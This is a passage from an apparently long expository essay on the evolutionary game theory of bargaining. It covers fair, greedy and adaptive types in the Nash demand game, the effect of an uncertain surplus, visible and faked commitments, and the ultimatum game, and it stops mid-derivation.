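Observing more agents reduced the deviation in every row. The decline was steady except in the third row, where going from 5 to 30 observed agents raised the deviation slightly, a difference that chance could easily produce.

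The improvement was largest when agents updated together every 50 periods, with the average payoff rising from 0.297 to 0.46 as the number of observed agents went from 5 to 100. Any agreement in this model divides the whole surplus, so two players who agree earn half each on average, and the rate of agreement is twice the average payoff. About 59 per cent of meetings ended in a deal when agents observed 5 others, and 92 per cent when they observed everyone.

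This runs against a common finding in computer optimisation, where strong selection makes a population settle too early on a mediocre solution. Dawid and Dermietzel explain that mutation soon produces all twelve types here, so the difficulty is getting everyone to use the same one rather than finding a good demand among many unknown ones. They accept that strong selection might do less well with a much finer grid of demands.

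### The effect of update timing

How often agents updated also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied. When agents updated every 50 periods instead of every 5, the deviation increased in three of the four comparisons that Dawid and Dermietzel made with groups of 5 or 100, although the evidence for an increase is weak for independent updating with groups of 5. The deviation fell only when agents updated together and copied the best of all 100.

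Their explanation for this last case is persuasive. After five meetings, an agent's average payoff depends heavily on whom it happened to meet. If everyone copies the top earner at the same moment, the whole population can adopt a type that merely got lucky. This is less likely after 50 meetings. It is also less likely when agents update independently, because a lucky streak then influences only those who update while it lasts.

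Luck of this kind can help greedy demands spread even when most players are fair, because the one-half threshold concerns average payoffs, which agents who copy recent winners don't observe. If 70 per cent of players are fair and 30 per cent are adaptive, a demand for everything earns only 0.3 on average. Yet in five meetings, a player who makes this demand has a 16 per cent chance of meeting at least three adaptive opponents and so earning 0.6 or more per meeting, while everyone else earns about 0.5. Over 50 meetings, the chance of beating the others falls to roughly one in a thousand.

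The benefit of frequent updating in the other cases is harder to explain. Dawid and Dermietzel suggest that it lets a population leave a bad state sooner. That can't be the whole explanation, because frequent updating also brings on the next breakdown sooner. If luck played no part in payoffs, updating together every 50 periods instead of every 5 would stretch the same history over ten times as many periods and, apart from the opening phase, leave the average deviation unchanged.

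Whether it was better for agents to update together or independently depended on group size and how often they updated. With groups of 5, updating together gave a larger deviation than updating independently when updates were rare (0.219 against 0.156) and a smaller one when they were frequent (0.089 against 0.131). With groups of 100, updating together gave a smaller deviation when updates were rare (0.033 against 0.083) and a larger one when they were frequent (0.050 against 0.041).

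Dawid and Dermietzel compared these settings by the number of payoffs an agent observes over 100 periods, which ranges from 10 to 2,000. When agents updated independently, the deviation was always smaller with more observations. When they updated together, it was smallest with 200 observations rather than 2,000. Who copies whom, and when, can therefore change how often agents reach agreement, even if the bargaining game and the available types stay the same.

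### Does this refute Ellingsen's result?

The simulations do not contradict Ellingsen's result, since every lasting period of agreement in the run described above was an equal split and no other pattern held for long. But they show that his result does not mean a noisy population will nearly always split equally. In the worst setting for which Dawid and Dermietzel report payoffs, two meetings in five failed.

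Neutral stability allows for this because adaptive newcomers may do as well as the fair incumbents. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) distinguishes neutrally stable strategies by whether such newcomers can "open doors" for others that do have an advantage. Strategies that allow this are relatively unstable, although no single newcomer can beat them. Fair players fail this stricter test because adaptive players can replace them, and greedy players can then invade.

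The same sequence occurs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and each does better in any one round by defecting. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes a population that plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then repeating the opponent's last move. Players who always cooperate do equally well there and can become common by chance. Defectors, whom tit-for-tat would have punished, can then exploit them. Fair players correspond to tit-for-tat, since both make greed unprofitable, and adaptive players to those who always cooperate.

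Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found that finite populations with these three strategies oscillate among all of them, even though always defecting is the only strategy that does strictly better against itself than any alternative does against it. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, simulated populations of 100 with a far larger set of strategies and let players leave their partners. Those populations also moved from one equilibrium to another through newcomers that were harmless in themselves.

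García and van Veelen report that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is safe from such indirect invasions, so instability is unavoidable there. In the demand game, however, instability arises only when the adaptive type is present, since a fair population is evolutionarily stable without it.

Carpenter's simulations, which also included an adaptive type, seem to give a different result. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, in most cases the populations moved much as the replicator dynamics predict and settled down. But Carpenter's larger populations had no mutation, so if greedy players die out, they never come back, and a fair majority has nothing left to resist. The two sets of simulations therefore test different things, and because they differ in several ways, we can't tell by comparing them whether population size or mutation makes the difference.

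A larger population reduces the role of chance. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) examines a game between two populations and finds that when both are very large, newcomers are very unlikely to take over if selection opposes them even weakly. Newcomers that do exactly as well as the incumbents can still take over. Adaptive bargainers can replace fair ones in this way, so a large population slows the drift but does not rule it out.

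If mutation continues, a small but steady pressure in favour of adaptive play may break down the equal split even without drift. In a population large enough for luck to average out, with the same types, mutation rate and proportional selection as in Dawid and Dermietzel's model, each update adds a few modest and greedy mutants. An adaptive player does better than a fair one against nearly all of them. When almost everyone is fair, this gives the adaptive type an advantage of about a third of 1 per cent per update. Mutation also turns one player in 1,200 adaptive each time. Together, these effects bring the adaptive players level with the fair ones within a few hundred updates. Demanding everything then becomes advantageous, and the equal split breaks down.

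The direction of that pressure depends on which mutants appear. Dawid and Dermietzel made all twelve types equally likely, and most of those types reward adaptive play, though mutants who always demanded everything would not. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, argue that small perturbations can determine whether a connected set of equilibria is stable, and that a model should include them explicitly. The mixtures of fair and adaptive players form such a set, and a slight payoff penalty for being adaptive would push the population back towards the fair type.

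## Why greed and flexibility coexist when the surplus is uncertain

When the surplus is known, greedy players appear and disappear. Ellingsen also found that greed can be permanent when the size of the surplus varies. If the environment is noisy enough, adaptive players survive together with greedy obstinate ones, and some meetings end without a deal.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen explains that "flexibility attracts greediness". Uncertainty rewards players who can adjust to the size of the surplus, and their presence makes greedy demands profitable.

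### A fixed demand is like a price

Suppose that obstinate players must fix an amount before anyone knows the size of the surplus, $S$, while adaptive players see both $S$ and their opponent's type. A player who demands $d$ gets it from an adaptive opponent if the surplus is at least $d$. If it is smaller, no deal is possible and both get nothing. On average the obstinate player earns

$$d\times P(S\ge d)$$

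from each adaptive opponent.

A shop faces the same problem when it sets a price without knowing how much each customer is willing to pay. A higher price brings in more from each sale but loses some sales. When the surplus is known, a higher demand loses no deals with adaptive opponents, so greedy demands escalate to the whole surplus. Calculating players reach a similar extreme in the one-shot game in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, where in every equilibrium any commitment they make is to the entire surplus.

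Uncertainty can stop the escalation earlier, because a player who raises a demand may lose deals that a less greedy player would have made.

### A surplus between 0.7 and 1.3

Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3, so that it averages 1. Two adaptive players split whatever there is and average 0.5 each.

A demand of up to 0.7 always succeeds against an adaptive player. Above 0.7, the chance of success is $(1.3-d)/0.6$, so the demand earns

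$$\frac{d\,(1.3-d)}{0.6}.$$

This expression peaks at $d=0.65$ and falls after that, so the best demand is 0.7, the largest amount certain to be available. It earns 0.7 from each adaptive opponent, compared with 0.67 for a demand of 0.8 and 0.5 for a demand of 1.

Such a demand can become common in a population that starts out entirely obstinate. Two players who demand half now agree only when the surplus is at least 1, which is half the time. Players do better by demanding somewhat less, and the population can settle on a demand of about 0.43. Even then, 28 per cent of meetings end without agreement, and players average only 0.31. An adaptive newcomer always reaches agreement with these players and averages 0.57, so adaptive players spread. Once they make up more than about 65 per cent of the population, a newcomer who demands 0.7 does better still.

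The obstinate players who demanded 0.43 die out, because they earn less than adaptive players against every opponent. That leaves adaptive and greedy players. If the adaptive share is $a$, greedy players earn $0.7a$. Adaptive players earn 0.5 from each other and an average of 0.3 from greedy opponents, or

$$0.5a+0.3(1-a).$$

The two payoffs are equal when $a=0.6$. The population is then 40 per cent greedy, and everyone averages 0.42 instead of 0.5. Two greedy players meet in 16 per cent of encounters and never agree, because they demand 1.4 between them and the surplus is at most 1.3.

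The next table shows what a newcomer with a fixed demand would earn in this population:

| Newcomer's demand | From an adaptive opponent | From a greedy opponent | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |

The demands between those in the table don't do better either. For a demand $x$ up to 0.6, the average is $x-\tfrac{2}{3}x^2$, which rises with $x$. Between 0.6 and 0.7 it is $0.6x$, which also rises, and above 0.7 it is $x(1.3-x)$, which falls. So no fixed demand other than 0.7 can invade.

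The proportions also recover from small shifts. If the greedy share rises to 41 per cent, greedy players earn 0.413 and adaptive players 0.418, so the greedy share falls again. Every rare newcomer therefore does strictly worse than the incumbents, which makes this mixture evolutionarily stable. No population was evolutionarily stable when the surplus was known. Although stable, this mixture loses 16 per cent of the surplus to conflict.

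### Why fair amounts disappear

Players who demand a fixed half cannot last in this setting, and the reason applies to any fixed demand. An adaptive player takes everything an obstinate opponent leaves, so no fixed demand can earn more against that opponent. When the surplus varies, every fixed demand earns strictly less, provided the opponent ever leaves anything, because it is sometimes too high to get a deal and sometimes too low to claim all that is left.

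An obstinate player can make up for this only by earning more than half the surplus from adaptive opponents. So if the two types coexist for long, the obstinate players must be greedy.

### More uncertainty can mean less conflict

When the surplus was known to be 1, greedy demands of 0.7 led to the same balance, but a newcomer demanding 0.8 could upset it. When the surplus is uncertain, that newcomer earns less than the incumbents.

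The same calculation works for other amounts of uncertainty. If the surplus is equally likely to be anywhere between $1-h$ and $1+h$, and $h$ is at most one third, the best greedy demand is $1-h$. The adaptive share settles at $2h$, everyone earns $2h(1-h)$ on average, and a fraction $(1-2h)^2$ of meetings fail.

| Range of the surplus | Greedy demand | Greedy share | Average payoff | Meetings that fail |
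|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.095 | 81% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.18 | 64% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.32 | 36% |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.42 | 16% |

Conflict is worst when the surplus is only slightly uncertain. The guaranteed amount is then almost as large as the average surplus, so greedy players can safely demand nearly all of that average from adaptive ones.

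With much more uncertainty, greed has little advantage. If the surplus ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, the best demand against adaptive players is 0.8. It fails a third of the time and earns 0.53 on average, barely more than the 0.5 an adaptive player gets by splitting. If the surplus ranges from 0 to 2, the best demand is 1, which succeeds half the time and earns exactly 0.5 on average.

In this example even the slightest uncertainty gives adaptive players an advantage, whereas Ellingsen's result is about sufficiently noisy environments. A threshold could arise if players had to give up some payoff to be adaptive. Suppose the surplus ranges from 0.99 to 1.01 and everyone demands 0.495. These players always agree, and an adaptive newcomer averages 0.505. The gain is only 0.01, so adaptive players would stay out if they had to give up more than that, but they could enter if the surplus were noisier.

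### Committing early or waiting

Two calculating players face the same choice without evolution when they can either commit before they know the size of the surplus or wait until they have seen it. Güth and Ritzberger (1999) found in *Preemption or Wait and See?* that when uncertainty is small enough, committing is better whatever the other side does. When uncertainty is greater, the outcome depends on how the possible sizes are distributed and on the players' attitudes to risk. In the example with a surplus between 0 and 2, a demand of 1 and an equal split both average 0.5 against an adaptive player, but the fixed demand yields either 1 or nothing, so a cautious player would prefer to split.

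Güth, Ritzberger and van Damme (2004), in *On the Nash bargaining solution with noise*, gave players in a demand game with an uncertain surplus the option of waiting. When uncertainty is small, the game has two strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates from either one does worse. In each, one player takes almost the whole surplus. This fits the pricing argument, because if the surplus is between 0.99 and 1.01, a player can commit to 0.99, and the other can do no better than wait and take the little that remains.

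Each of these equilibria has a definite winner, whereas in Ellingsen's setting two greedy players sometimes meet, both commit, and get nothing. Players could avoid this if they had recognisable roles. For example, sellers might always commit to 0.7 and buyers might always wait. No meeting would then fail, and a person who was a seller half the time would average 0.5 instead of 0.42.

The outcome also depends on the kind of commitment. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* (2002), a commitment that determines only who makes the first offer approximately restores the more balanced Nash bargaining solution. Players still commit in every case the paper considers, despite the risk of a breakdown.

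### Committing to an amount or to a share

All the obstinate players so far have committed to a fixed amount. A player could instead commit to half the surplus, demanding 0.4 when the surplus is 0.8 and 0.6 when it is 1.2. This commitment is still obstinate, since it doesn't depend on the opponent, but two players who both make it always agree. They average 0.5 against each other and against adaptive players, just as fair players do when the surplus is known.

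Fair players, who insist on half the surplus, can also keep out greedy amounts, even when they are only 29 per cent of the population. When the surplus is between 0.7 and 1.3, fair players never leave more than 0.65, so a newcomer who demands 0.7 gets nothing from them. If a share $a$ of the population is adaptive and the rest are fair, the newcomer earns $0.7a$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $a$ is more than 71 per cent.

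However, greedy players can commit to shares too. A player who insists on the whole surplus, whatever its size, never demands more than an adaptive opponent can concede. This player averages $a$, so fair players must again make up at least half the population to keep greed from being advantageous.

Such a player could also invade the earlier mixture of 60 per cent adaptive players and 40 per cent who demand 0.7, where it would earn 0.6 compared with 0.42 for the incumbents. Having to name a number without knowing the size of the surplus kept greedy players in check. Once they can commit to a share, they no longer risk asking for too much, and demands can escalate just as they do when the surplus is known.

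A fair rule can't easily displace that mixture either. A lone newcomer committed to demanding half of whatever surplus there is would earn 0.5 from adaptive opponents and nothing from greedy ones, averaging 0.3. So the rule can protect an equal split that already exists, but players who follow it can establish one only if they arrive in large enough numbers or deal mainly with each other.

Committing to a share also requires both sides to agree on how to measure the surplus. A union that insists on a fixed wage can tell at once whether the employer has met its demand. If it insists on half the gains from a new machine, the employer may understate those gains. A fixed amount is easier to enforce, but the employer may be unable to pay it in a bad year.

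The rules of a bargaining game can specify what happens when a player demands more than the surplus. Britz (2013), in *Optimal value commitment in bilateral bargaining*, studied a surplus that shrinks while two impatient players bargain. A player's commitment to an amount binds only until the surplus shrinks below it. Britz's game is different, but a similar escape clause in the demand game can save individual deals while encouraging players to demand more. Suppose that greedy players in the example split equally with adaptive opponents whenever the surplus is too small for their fixed demand. The best demand against adaptive players then rises from 0.7 to about 0.87, because asking for too much no longer means losing everything.

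### A conflicting account of the result

Ellingsen states that enough noise brings adaptive and greedy players into the population together, but Khan summarises the result as saying that with some perturbation in the size of the surplus, a stable population consists only of fair players.

Both could be true, but of different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose fair players always demand half of the actual surplus, while adaptive players have to estimate its size. An adaptive player who overestimates it even slightly asks a fair opponent for too much and gets nothing. If adaptive players overestimate as often as they underestimate, they earn only about 0.25 from fair opponents, while fair players earn 0.5 from each other. Fair players would then drive out adaptive ones, as Khan describes. But if adaptive players see the exact surplus and obstinate players have to guess it, as in the example above,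 adaptive players have the advantage and fair players disappear.

The amount of noise could also explain the difference, if a little favours fair players and more favours adaptive ones. Khan does not specify the perturbation or derive the claim, so we cannot tell from the summary which explanation is right. The summary is therefore not a reason to reject Ellingsen's conclusion about sufficiently noisy environments.

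## Commitments that the other side cannot see

In both of Ellingsen's settings, adaptive players know what an opponent is committed to before they make a demand. Greedy players depend on this. An adaptive player facing a demand of 0.9 asks for only 0.1 because it knows that asking for more would leave it with nothing. If it didn't know what the greedy player was committed to, it would have no reason to ask for so little, and the commitment would only prevent a deal.

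Suppose adaptive players never recognise anyone and demand half from every opponent, which is their best reply as long as nearly everyone else demands half too. A greedy newcomer then gets nothing. A fair player does just as well unrecognised, because its opponents demand half anyway.

Players who can't see whether an opponent is greedy may still give way if they know greed is common. In the anonymous mixture of modest and greedy players described earlier, modest players benefit from their restraint because so many others are greedy, whatever their particular opponent has done. One more player who secretly commits to 0.6 wins no extra concession.

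### When adaptive players sometimes recognise greed

Now let adaptive players recognise a greedy opponent with probability $q$ and demand half when they don't. In a population of fair and adaptive players, with an adaptive share of $a$, a newcomer who demands $d$ earns

$$d\times q\times a.$$

The incumbents earn 0.5, so a demand for everything can invade only if $qa$ is greater than one half. Smaller demands need more adaptive players or better recognition:

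| Recognition | Adaptive share needed to demand 1 | To demand 0.9 | To demand 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 50% | above 56% | above 83% |
| 80% | above 62.5% | above 69% | impossible |
| 60% | above 83% | above 93% | impossible |
| 50% or less | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If recognition is no better than one half, every mix of fair and adaptive players is protected against greed, even an entirely adaptive population. The drift from fair to adaptive players that preceded the collapse in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations would then be harmless, at least on average payoffs.

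A similar condition determines whether greedy players decline when they are already numerous. If they demand everything, they earn $qa$, while fair and adaptive players earn half of their combined share of the population. Greedy players therefore decline whenever the ratio of fair to adaptive players is above $2q-1$. With perfect recognition, fair players have to outnumber adaptive ones. With 60 per cent recognition, there only have to be more than one fair player for every five adaptive ones.

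Poor recognition also makes it harder for greedy players to invade when the surplus is uncertain. In the example with a surplus between 0.7 and 1.3, a fixed demand of 0.7 could invade an entirely adaptive population because it earned 0.7 against the incumbents' 0.5. If adaptive players demand half of the actual surplus from anyone they don't recognise, the newcomer earns $0.7q$, so it must be recognised more than 71 per cent of the time to invade.

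### Seeing clearly on occasion, or dimly all the time

This calculation assumes that adaptive players either identify a greedy opponent with certainty or notice nothing, and that they never mistake a fair player for a greedy one. Real signs of commitment are usually less reliable, which makes it even harder for greedy players to succeed.

Suppose that 1 per cent of players are greedy and demand 0.9. A visible sign of greed is accurate for 90 per cent of players, appearing in 90 per cent of greedy players and 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 opponents, 9 greedy players and 99 others show the sign, so only about 8 per cent of those who show it are greedy. An adaptive player should therefore ignore the sign, because demanding half from these opponents gets it 0.46 on average, while conceding gets it 0.1.

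In general, conceding to a demand of $d$ is worthwhile only if a fraction greater than $2d-1$ of those who show the sign really are committed. For a demand of 0.9, that means more than 80 per cent. With a sign this reliable, greedy players would already have to make up about 31 per cent of the population, so they can't spread when they are rare.

In more general models, a small chance of observing preferences perfectly can also have different effects from a signal that is always noisy. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, let players observe each other's preferences always, never or with some probability. When nobody can observe preferences, every strict equilibrium is stable, including the equal split, since a player who demands anything else does worse. They found that even a tiny chance of perfect observation can destabilise some inefficient strict equilibria.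 Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this doesn't happen if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. The equal split is efficient, so it isn't among the equilibria that can be destabilised this way.

### Why the order of moves matters

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) compares this game with a two-stage version of the demand game. Tough behaviour survives in the two-stage game, and almost all of the surplus may be wasted. In the ultimatum game, selection eliminates tough behaviour as long as the proposer doesn't directly observe the responder's commitment to rejecting low offers.

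A two-stage game shows how so much waste can last. Each player either commits to a demand in the first stage or waits. A player who waits sees the other's demand and replies to it in the second stage. If both wait, they split equally. The order of moves reveals the commitment, so nobody has to judge an opponent's character.

Let demands come in steps of 0.01, and let players who wait refuse a share of zero, which costs them nothing. The largest demand that anyone will concede is then 0.99. The population can settle with 98 per cent of players committed to 0.99 and 2 per cent waiting. Everyone earns about 0.02, and 96 per cent of the surplus is lost. A fair newcomer earns only 0.01, and a newcomer who demands everything earns nothing. (A fair majority is also stable in this game, so toughness can survive but doesn't have to.)

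The escalation stops at 0.99 because waiting players refuse a zero share. If they accepted one, a player who demanded everything would do better than the incumbents. Poulsen (2004), in *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, found that efficiency depends crucially on what players do when they are indifferent. Under some tie-breaking rules, the waste approaches the whole surplus as the number of possible demands grows. In the example, steps of 0.001 would raise the loss to 99.6 per cent.

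*Evolution of Preferences* also shows that a stable outcome must be efficient when players can observe each other's preferences. The simple two-stage game still stays wasteful because it excludes a type of newcomer that this result allows, one who demands 0.99 from everybody else but splits equally with its own kind. Such a newcomer earns as much as the greedy incumbents when it meets them or the players who wait, and it earns half instead of nothing when it meets another like itself, so it can spread.

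In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse only after the offer is made, too late to influence it. If proposers offer 0.1, a responder who insists on half gets nothing, while one who accepts low offers gets 0.1. If proposers offer half, both types of responder earn the same, so those who accept low offers can become common by chance, and then stingy proposers do better than generous ones. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, trace this sequence in a game with only two possible offers. They find that unfair offers almost always prevail in the long run when players inherit fixed strategies.

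### How much visibility a responder needs

A responder who can show a commitment in advance is in a much better position. Suppose a proposer learns the responder's minimum with probability $s$ and offers exactly that. Otherwise the proposer makes the usual offer. A responder who insists on half earns $0.5s$ on average. A responder who accepts anything gets nothing when the proposer knows this and the usual offer when the proposer doesn't. If the usual offer is 0.1, that responder averages $0.1(1-s)$, so insisting on half is better when $s$ is above about 17 per cent. If the usual offer is 0.4, $s$ must be above about 44 per cent.

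A little recognition can support commitment in the ultimatum game but not in the demand game, because a greedy player in a fair population gives up a guaranteed half share, while a responder who rejects low offers from stingy proposers gives up very little.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, simulated the ultimatum game at every level of visibility from 0 to 1. Each individual has a minimum acceptable offer, an offer it makes when it knows nothing about the responder, and a highest minimum it will match when it knows what the responder will accept. All three evolve, and mutations change them by at most 0.1 at a time.

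When proposers cannot see responders' minimums, minimums and offers stay low. They remain somewhat above zero only because mutation keeps producing variety and a stingy proposer loses more from a rejection than the responder does. With full visibility, the advantage shifts to responders, because proposers do best to match any minimum that leaves them something. Between these extremes, more visibility raises the average minimum, and offers to responders whose minimums are unknown rise with it. Responders who commit because proposers sometimes see their minimums also reject low offers when their minimums are hidden, so a low offer is risky even when the proposer sees no commitment.

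Akdeniz and van Veelen also compared models with data from human experiments. If rejecting an offer only did harm, the most common minimum acceptable offer should be zero, and higher minimums should be steadily rarer. In the pooled data, more people set a minimum between a quarter and a half of the money than below a quarter. This counts against models that rely on noise alone. It fits commitment, though it doesn't rule out other ways refusing might benefit people.

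*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports a more direct test, in which 288 students in Jena divided 12 euros over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. The responder chose a minimum in every treatment, and the proposer saw it before making an offer in one treatment but not in another. If there was no deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing.

By the end, visible minimums were about 2.7 euros higher than hidden ones, responders earned about 2.3 euros more when their minimums were visible, and agreement was 21 percentage points more likely. Proposers earned about the same in both treatments, apparently because reaching more deals made up for their larger concessions.

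However, responders exploited visibility much less than self-interest would suggest. They could have insisted on 10 euros, leaving proposers with only the 2 they would get anyway. Nobody did, and most minimums were close to the equal split of 6. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities explain this best. Participants brought those attitudes to the experiment, so it supports the claim that visible commitments win concessions but doesn't show how selection would change them.

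### Why moderate toughness can win

A commitment can also be a matter of degree. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, Heifetz and Segev (2004) studied players who differ in inherent toughness and bargain under asymmetric information. They found that, for an important class of bargaining procedures, the population eventually consists of moderately tough players. In their model, the opponent observes a player's toughness and adjusts to it, so the result isn't about unseen commitments.

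The following example shows why moderation can be best. A seller owns something that is worthless to her, and buyers value it at anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A tough seller bargains as though it were worth $t$ to her. There is a sale only if the buyer values it at $t$ or more, and the price is halfway between $t$ and the buyer's value. Counting the buyers who walk away, her average payoff is

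$$\frac14+\frac t2-\frac{3t^2}{4}.$$

The seller's payoff rises from 0.25 without toughness to 0.33 when $t$ is one third, then falls back to 0.25 at two thirds, where the sales she loses cancel out the better prices. As with a fixed demand when the surplus is uncertain, the risk of losing the deal can be worth taking only if it is small. If buyers couldn't see how tough she was and paid what they would pay any other seller, her toughness would only lose her sales.

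### Refusing deals to hold others back

In a small population, a responder has a reason to refuse a bad offer even if nobody knows about the refusal in advance. Selection depends on how a player does compared with others, and a responder who loses little by refusing may make the proposer lose a lot.

Suppose there are $N$ players and one of them receives an offer of $x$. By refusing, the responder loses $x$ and the proposer loses $1-x$, which lowers the average payoff of the other $N-1$ players by $(1-x)/(N-1)$. The responder comes out ahead of them if

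$$x<\frac{1}{N}.$$

In a population of 10, it is advantageous to refuse any offer below 10 per cent of the surplus, but in a population of 10,000 this threshold falls to 0.01 per cent.

Huck and Oechssler's main model uses this effect. Some responders accept every offer, while revengeful responders reject unfair ones. Proposers can't tell which type they face, but they know how common each type is and choose the offer with the highest expected payoff. If an unfair offer gives the responder 1 per cent of the surplus, revengeful responders spread in any population of fewer than 100. Once they make up roughly half the population, everyone offers an equal split and the two types earn the same. Larger populations can reach the same outcome if people interact in groups of fewer than 100.

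This is the opposite of what Huck and Oechssler found for fixed strategies. Vengeful responders succeed when proposers react to their share of the population, even though the proposers know nothing about the individual they face.

Konrad and Morath (2014), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, applied the same concern with relative payoffs to take-it-or-leave-it offers in finite populations where players may have private information. Responders reject some offers that would leave them better off than no deal. Proposers make more attractive offers than they would if they cared only about their own payoffs, but trade is still less likely, and it may fail even when the responder has no private information.

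An observer could easily mistake this behaviour for a wish to punish selfish proposers or a preference for one's own group. Konrad and Morath (2015) studied small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, and found that selection leads players to reject a wider range of peaceful settlements in favour of violence. In both cases the refusals work by holding rivals back, so they should matter much less in a large population.

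### Faked commitment

When commitment is visible, a player would do even better to look committed and then give way when necessary. Huck and Oechssler assume that players can't recognise each other's types, partly because every responder would like to pass for a revengeful one. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe the interests of proposers and responders as partly aligned. Responders with high minimums want proposers to know about them, while those with low minimums would rather hide theirs.

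Bluffers can enter a population even when its fair majority keeps out every greedy type. Suppose, for example, that 70 per cent of players are fair and 30 per cent are adaptive. A player truly committed to 0.9 earns 0.27. A bluffer who appears committed to 0.9, but settles for half with anyone who won't give way, earns 0.62.

But the more players bluff, the less reason others have to believe them. An adaptive player who stands firm against a bluffer gets half, instead of the 0.1 from conceding. As calculated earlier, conceding to an apparent commitment to 0.9 is worthwhile only if at least 80 per cent of the players displaying it are sincere. If bluffers are more common than that allows, players who ignore the display do better and should spread. A demand of 0.6 can withstand more bluffing, because conceding to it is worthwhile even if nearly four in five of the players making it are bluffing.

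If nobody believes displays of commitment, adaptive players in the demand game go back to demanding half, and demanding more than half is no longer an advantage. In the ultimatum game, proposers go back to making low offers, and responders who really would refuse can no longer deter such offers by showing their commitment.

A signal can stay believable if it costs a bluffer more than it costs a sincere player. Schelling's bet with a third party has this property, since a buyer who never retreats never pays the forfeit. In the 70–30 population, the bluffer gains 0.4 from each adaptive opponent but must retreat from each fair one, so a forfeit above about 0.17 per retreat makes the bluff unprofitable.

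In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. In some meetings, players with greater cognitive sophistication can deceive less sophisticated opponents. In the rest, players observe each other's preferences. Sophistication is costly, and under mild assumptions an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

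Repeated observation also makes bluffing harder. In an earlier model by Nowak and colleagues, which Akdeniz and van Veelen adapted, proposers sometimes learn which offers a responder has accepted before. Someone who claims to insist on half but once took 0.2 may be offered 0.2 again. But a record of past behaviour does not prove a binding commitment, since a calculating player may turn down bad deals for a while to look obstinate.

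Akdeniz and van Veelen cite evidence that people can predict with some success who will reject an offer, even without a record of past behaviour. They would have to guess less if a machine could verify commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders announced both the minimum they would accept and a penalty for backing down from it. Many chose a penalty too small to bind them, and proposers conceded more when the commitment was credible.

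A player who recognises a greedy opponent can collect what that opponent leaves, so selection favours recognition whenever such opponents are present. But if the recognition rate rises above one half, greedy players can again exploit a sufficiently large adaptive majority. The individual benefit of recognition is small while greedy players are rare. If 1 per cent of opponents demand 0.9, perfect recognition adds only 0.001 to a player's average payoff, so even a slight loss of payoff from studying opponents could outweigh it.

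## What it costs to be adaptive

So far, identifying opponents and working out replies has not reduced adaptive players' payoff. Suppose that it now reduces it by $k$ per meeting. When the surplus is known, an adaptive newcomer to a population of fair players earns $0.5-k$, while the fair players earn 0.5. Modest and greedy newcomers already did worse than fair players. So for any positive $k$, the all-fair population is evolutionarily stable, where before it was only neutrally stable.

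The cost also reverses the drift that lets greedy players in, since adaptive players now earn less than fair ones. But in a small population, chance can outweigh a tiny cost. Among 100 players who copy each other in proportion to payoffs, adaptive play that starts with one player has a 2 per cent chance of spreading to half the population if it has no cost. By a standard approximation, a cost of 0.001 lowers that chance to 1.8 per cent, a cost of 0.01 to 0.6 per cent, and a cost of 0.05 to about one in 100,000.

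Constant mutation also helps offset a small cost of being adaptive. In Dawid and Dermietzel's setting, it produces a few modest and greedy players, who give adaptive players an advantage of about 0.0017 per meeting when almost everyone is fair. A cost below that slows the rise of adaptive play but does not stop it. A cost of 0.01 would hold adaptive players to about 5 per cent of a large population, far below the 50 per cent at which demanding everything becomes profitable.

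When the surplus is uncertain, the same cost makes everyone worse off. In the earlier example with a surplus between 0.7 and 1.3, the population settled at 60 per cent adaptive and 40 per cent greedy, with an average payoff of 0.42. If being adaptive costs 0.05, the two types earn the same when only half the population is adaptive. The share of meetings that fail rises from 16 to 25 per cent, and everyone earns 0.35. Greedy players don't bear the cost, but they lose just as much because they meet fewer adaptive players.

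### Pretending to be obstinate

These calculations assume that adaptive players can recognise an obstinate opponent. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied players who can't. In their model, some players are obstinate and never accept less than they demand. The rest are rational and know how common obstinate players are, but not whether they are facing one. Rational players can also pretend to be obstinate by making the same demand.

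Suppose two players each demand 0.6. Either can yield at any moment, which leaves it with 0.4 and gives the opponent 0.6. Both discount the future at a rate $r$, so a payoff that arrives after time $t$ is worth $e^{-rt}$ times what it would be worth immediately.

A rational player who waits a little longer loses interest on the 0.4 it could have now, at a rate of $0.4r$. In return, the opponent might yield first, which would be worth an extra 0.2. If the opponent yields at a rate $\lambda$, waiting and yielding are equally good when

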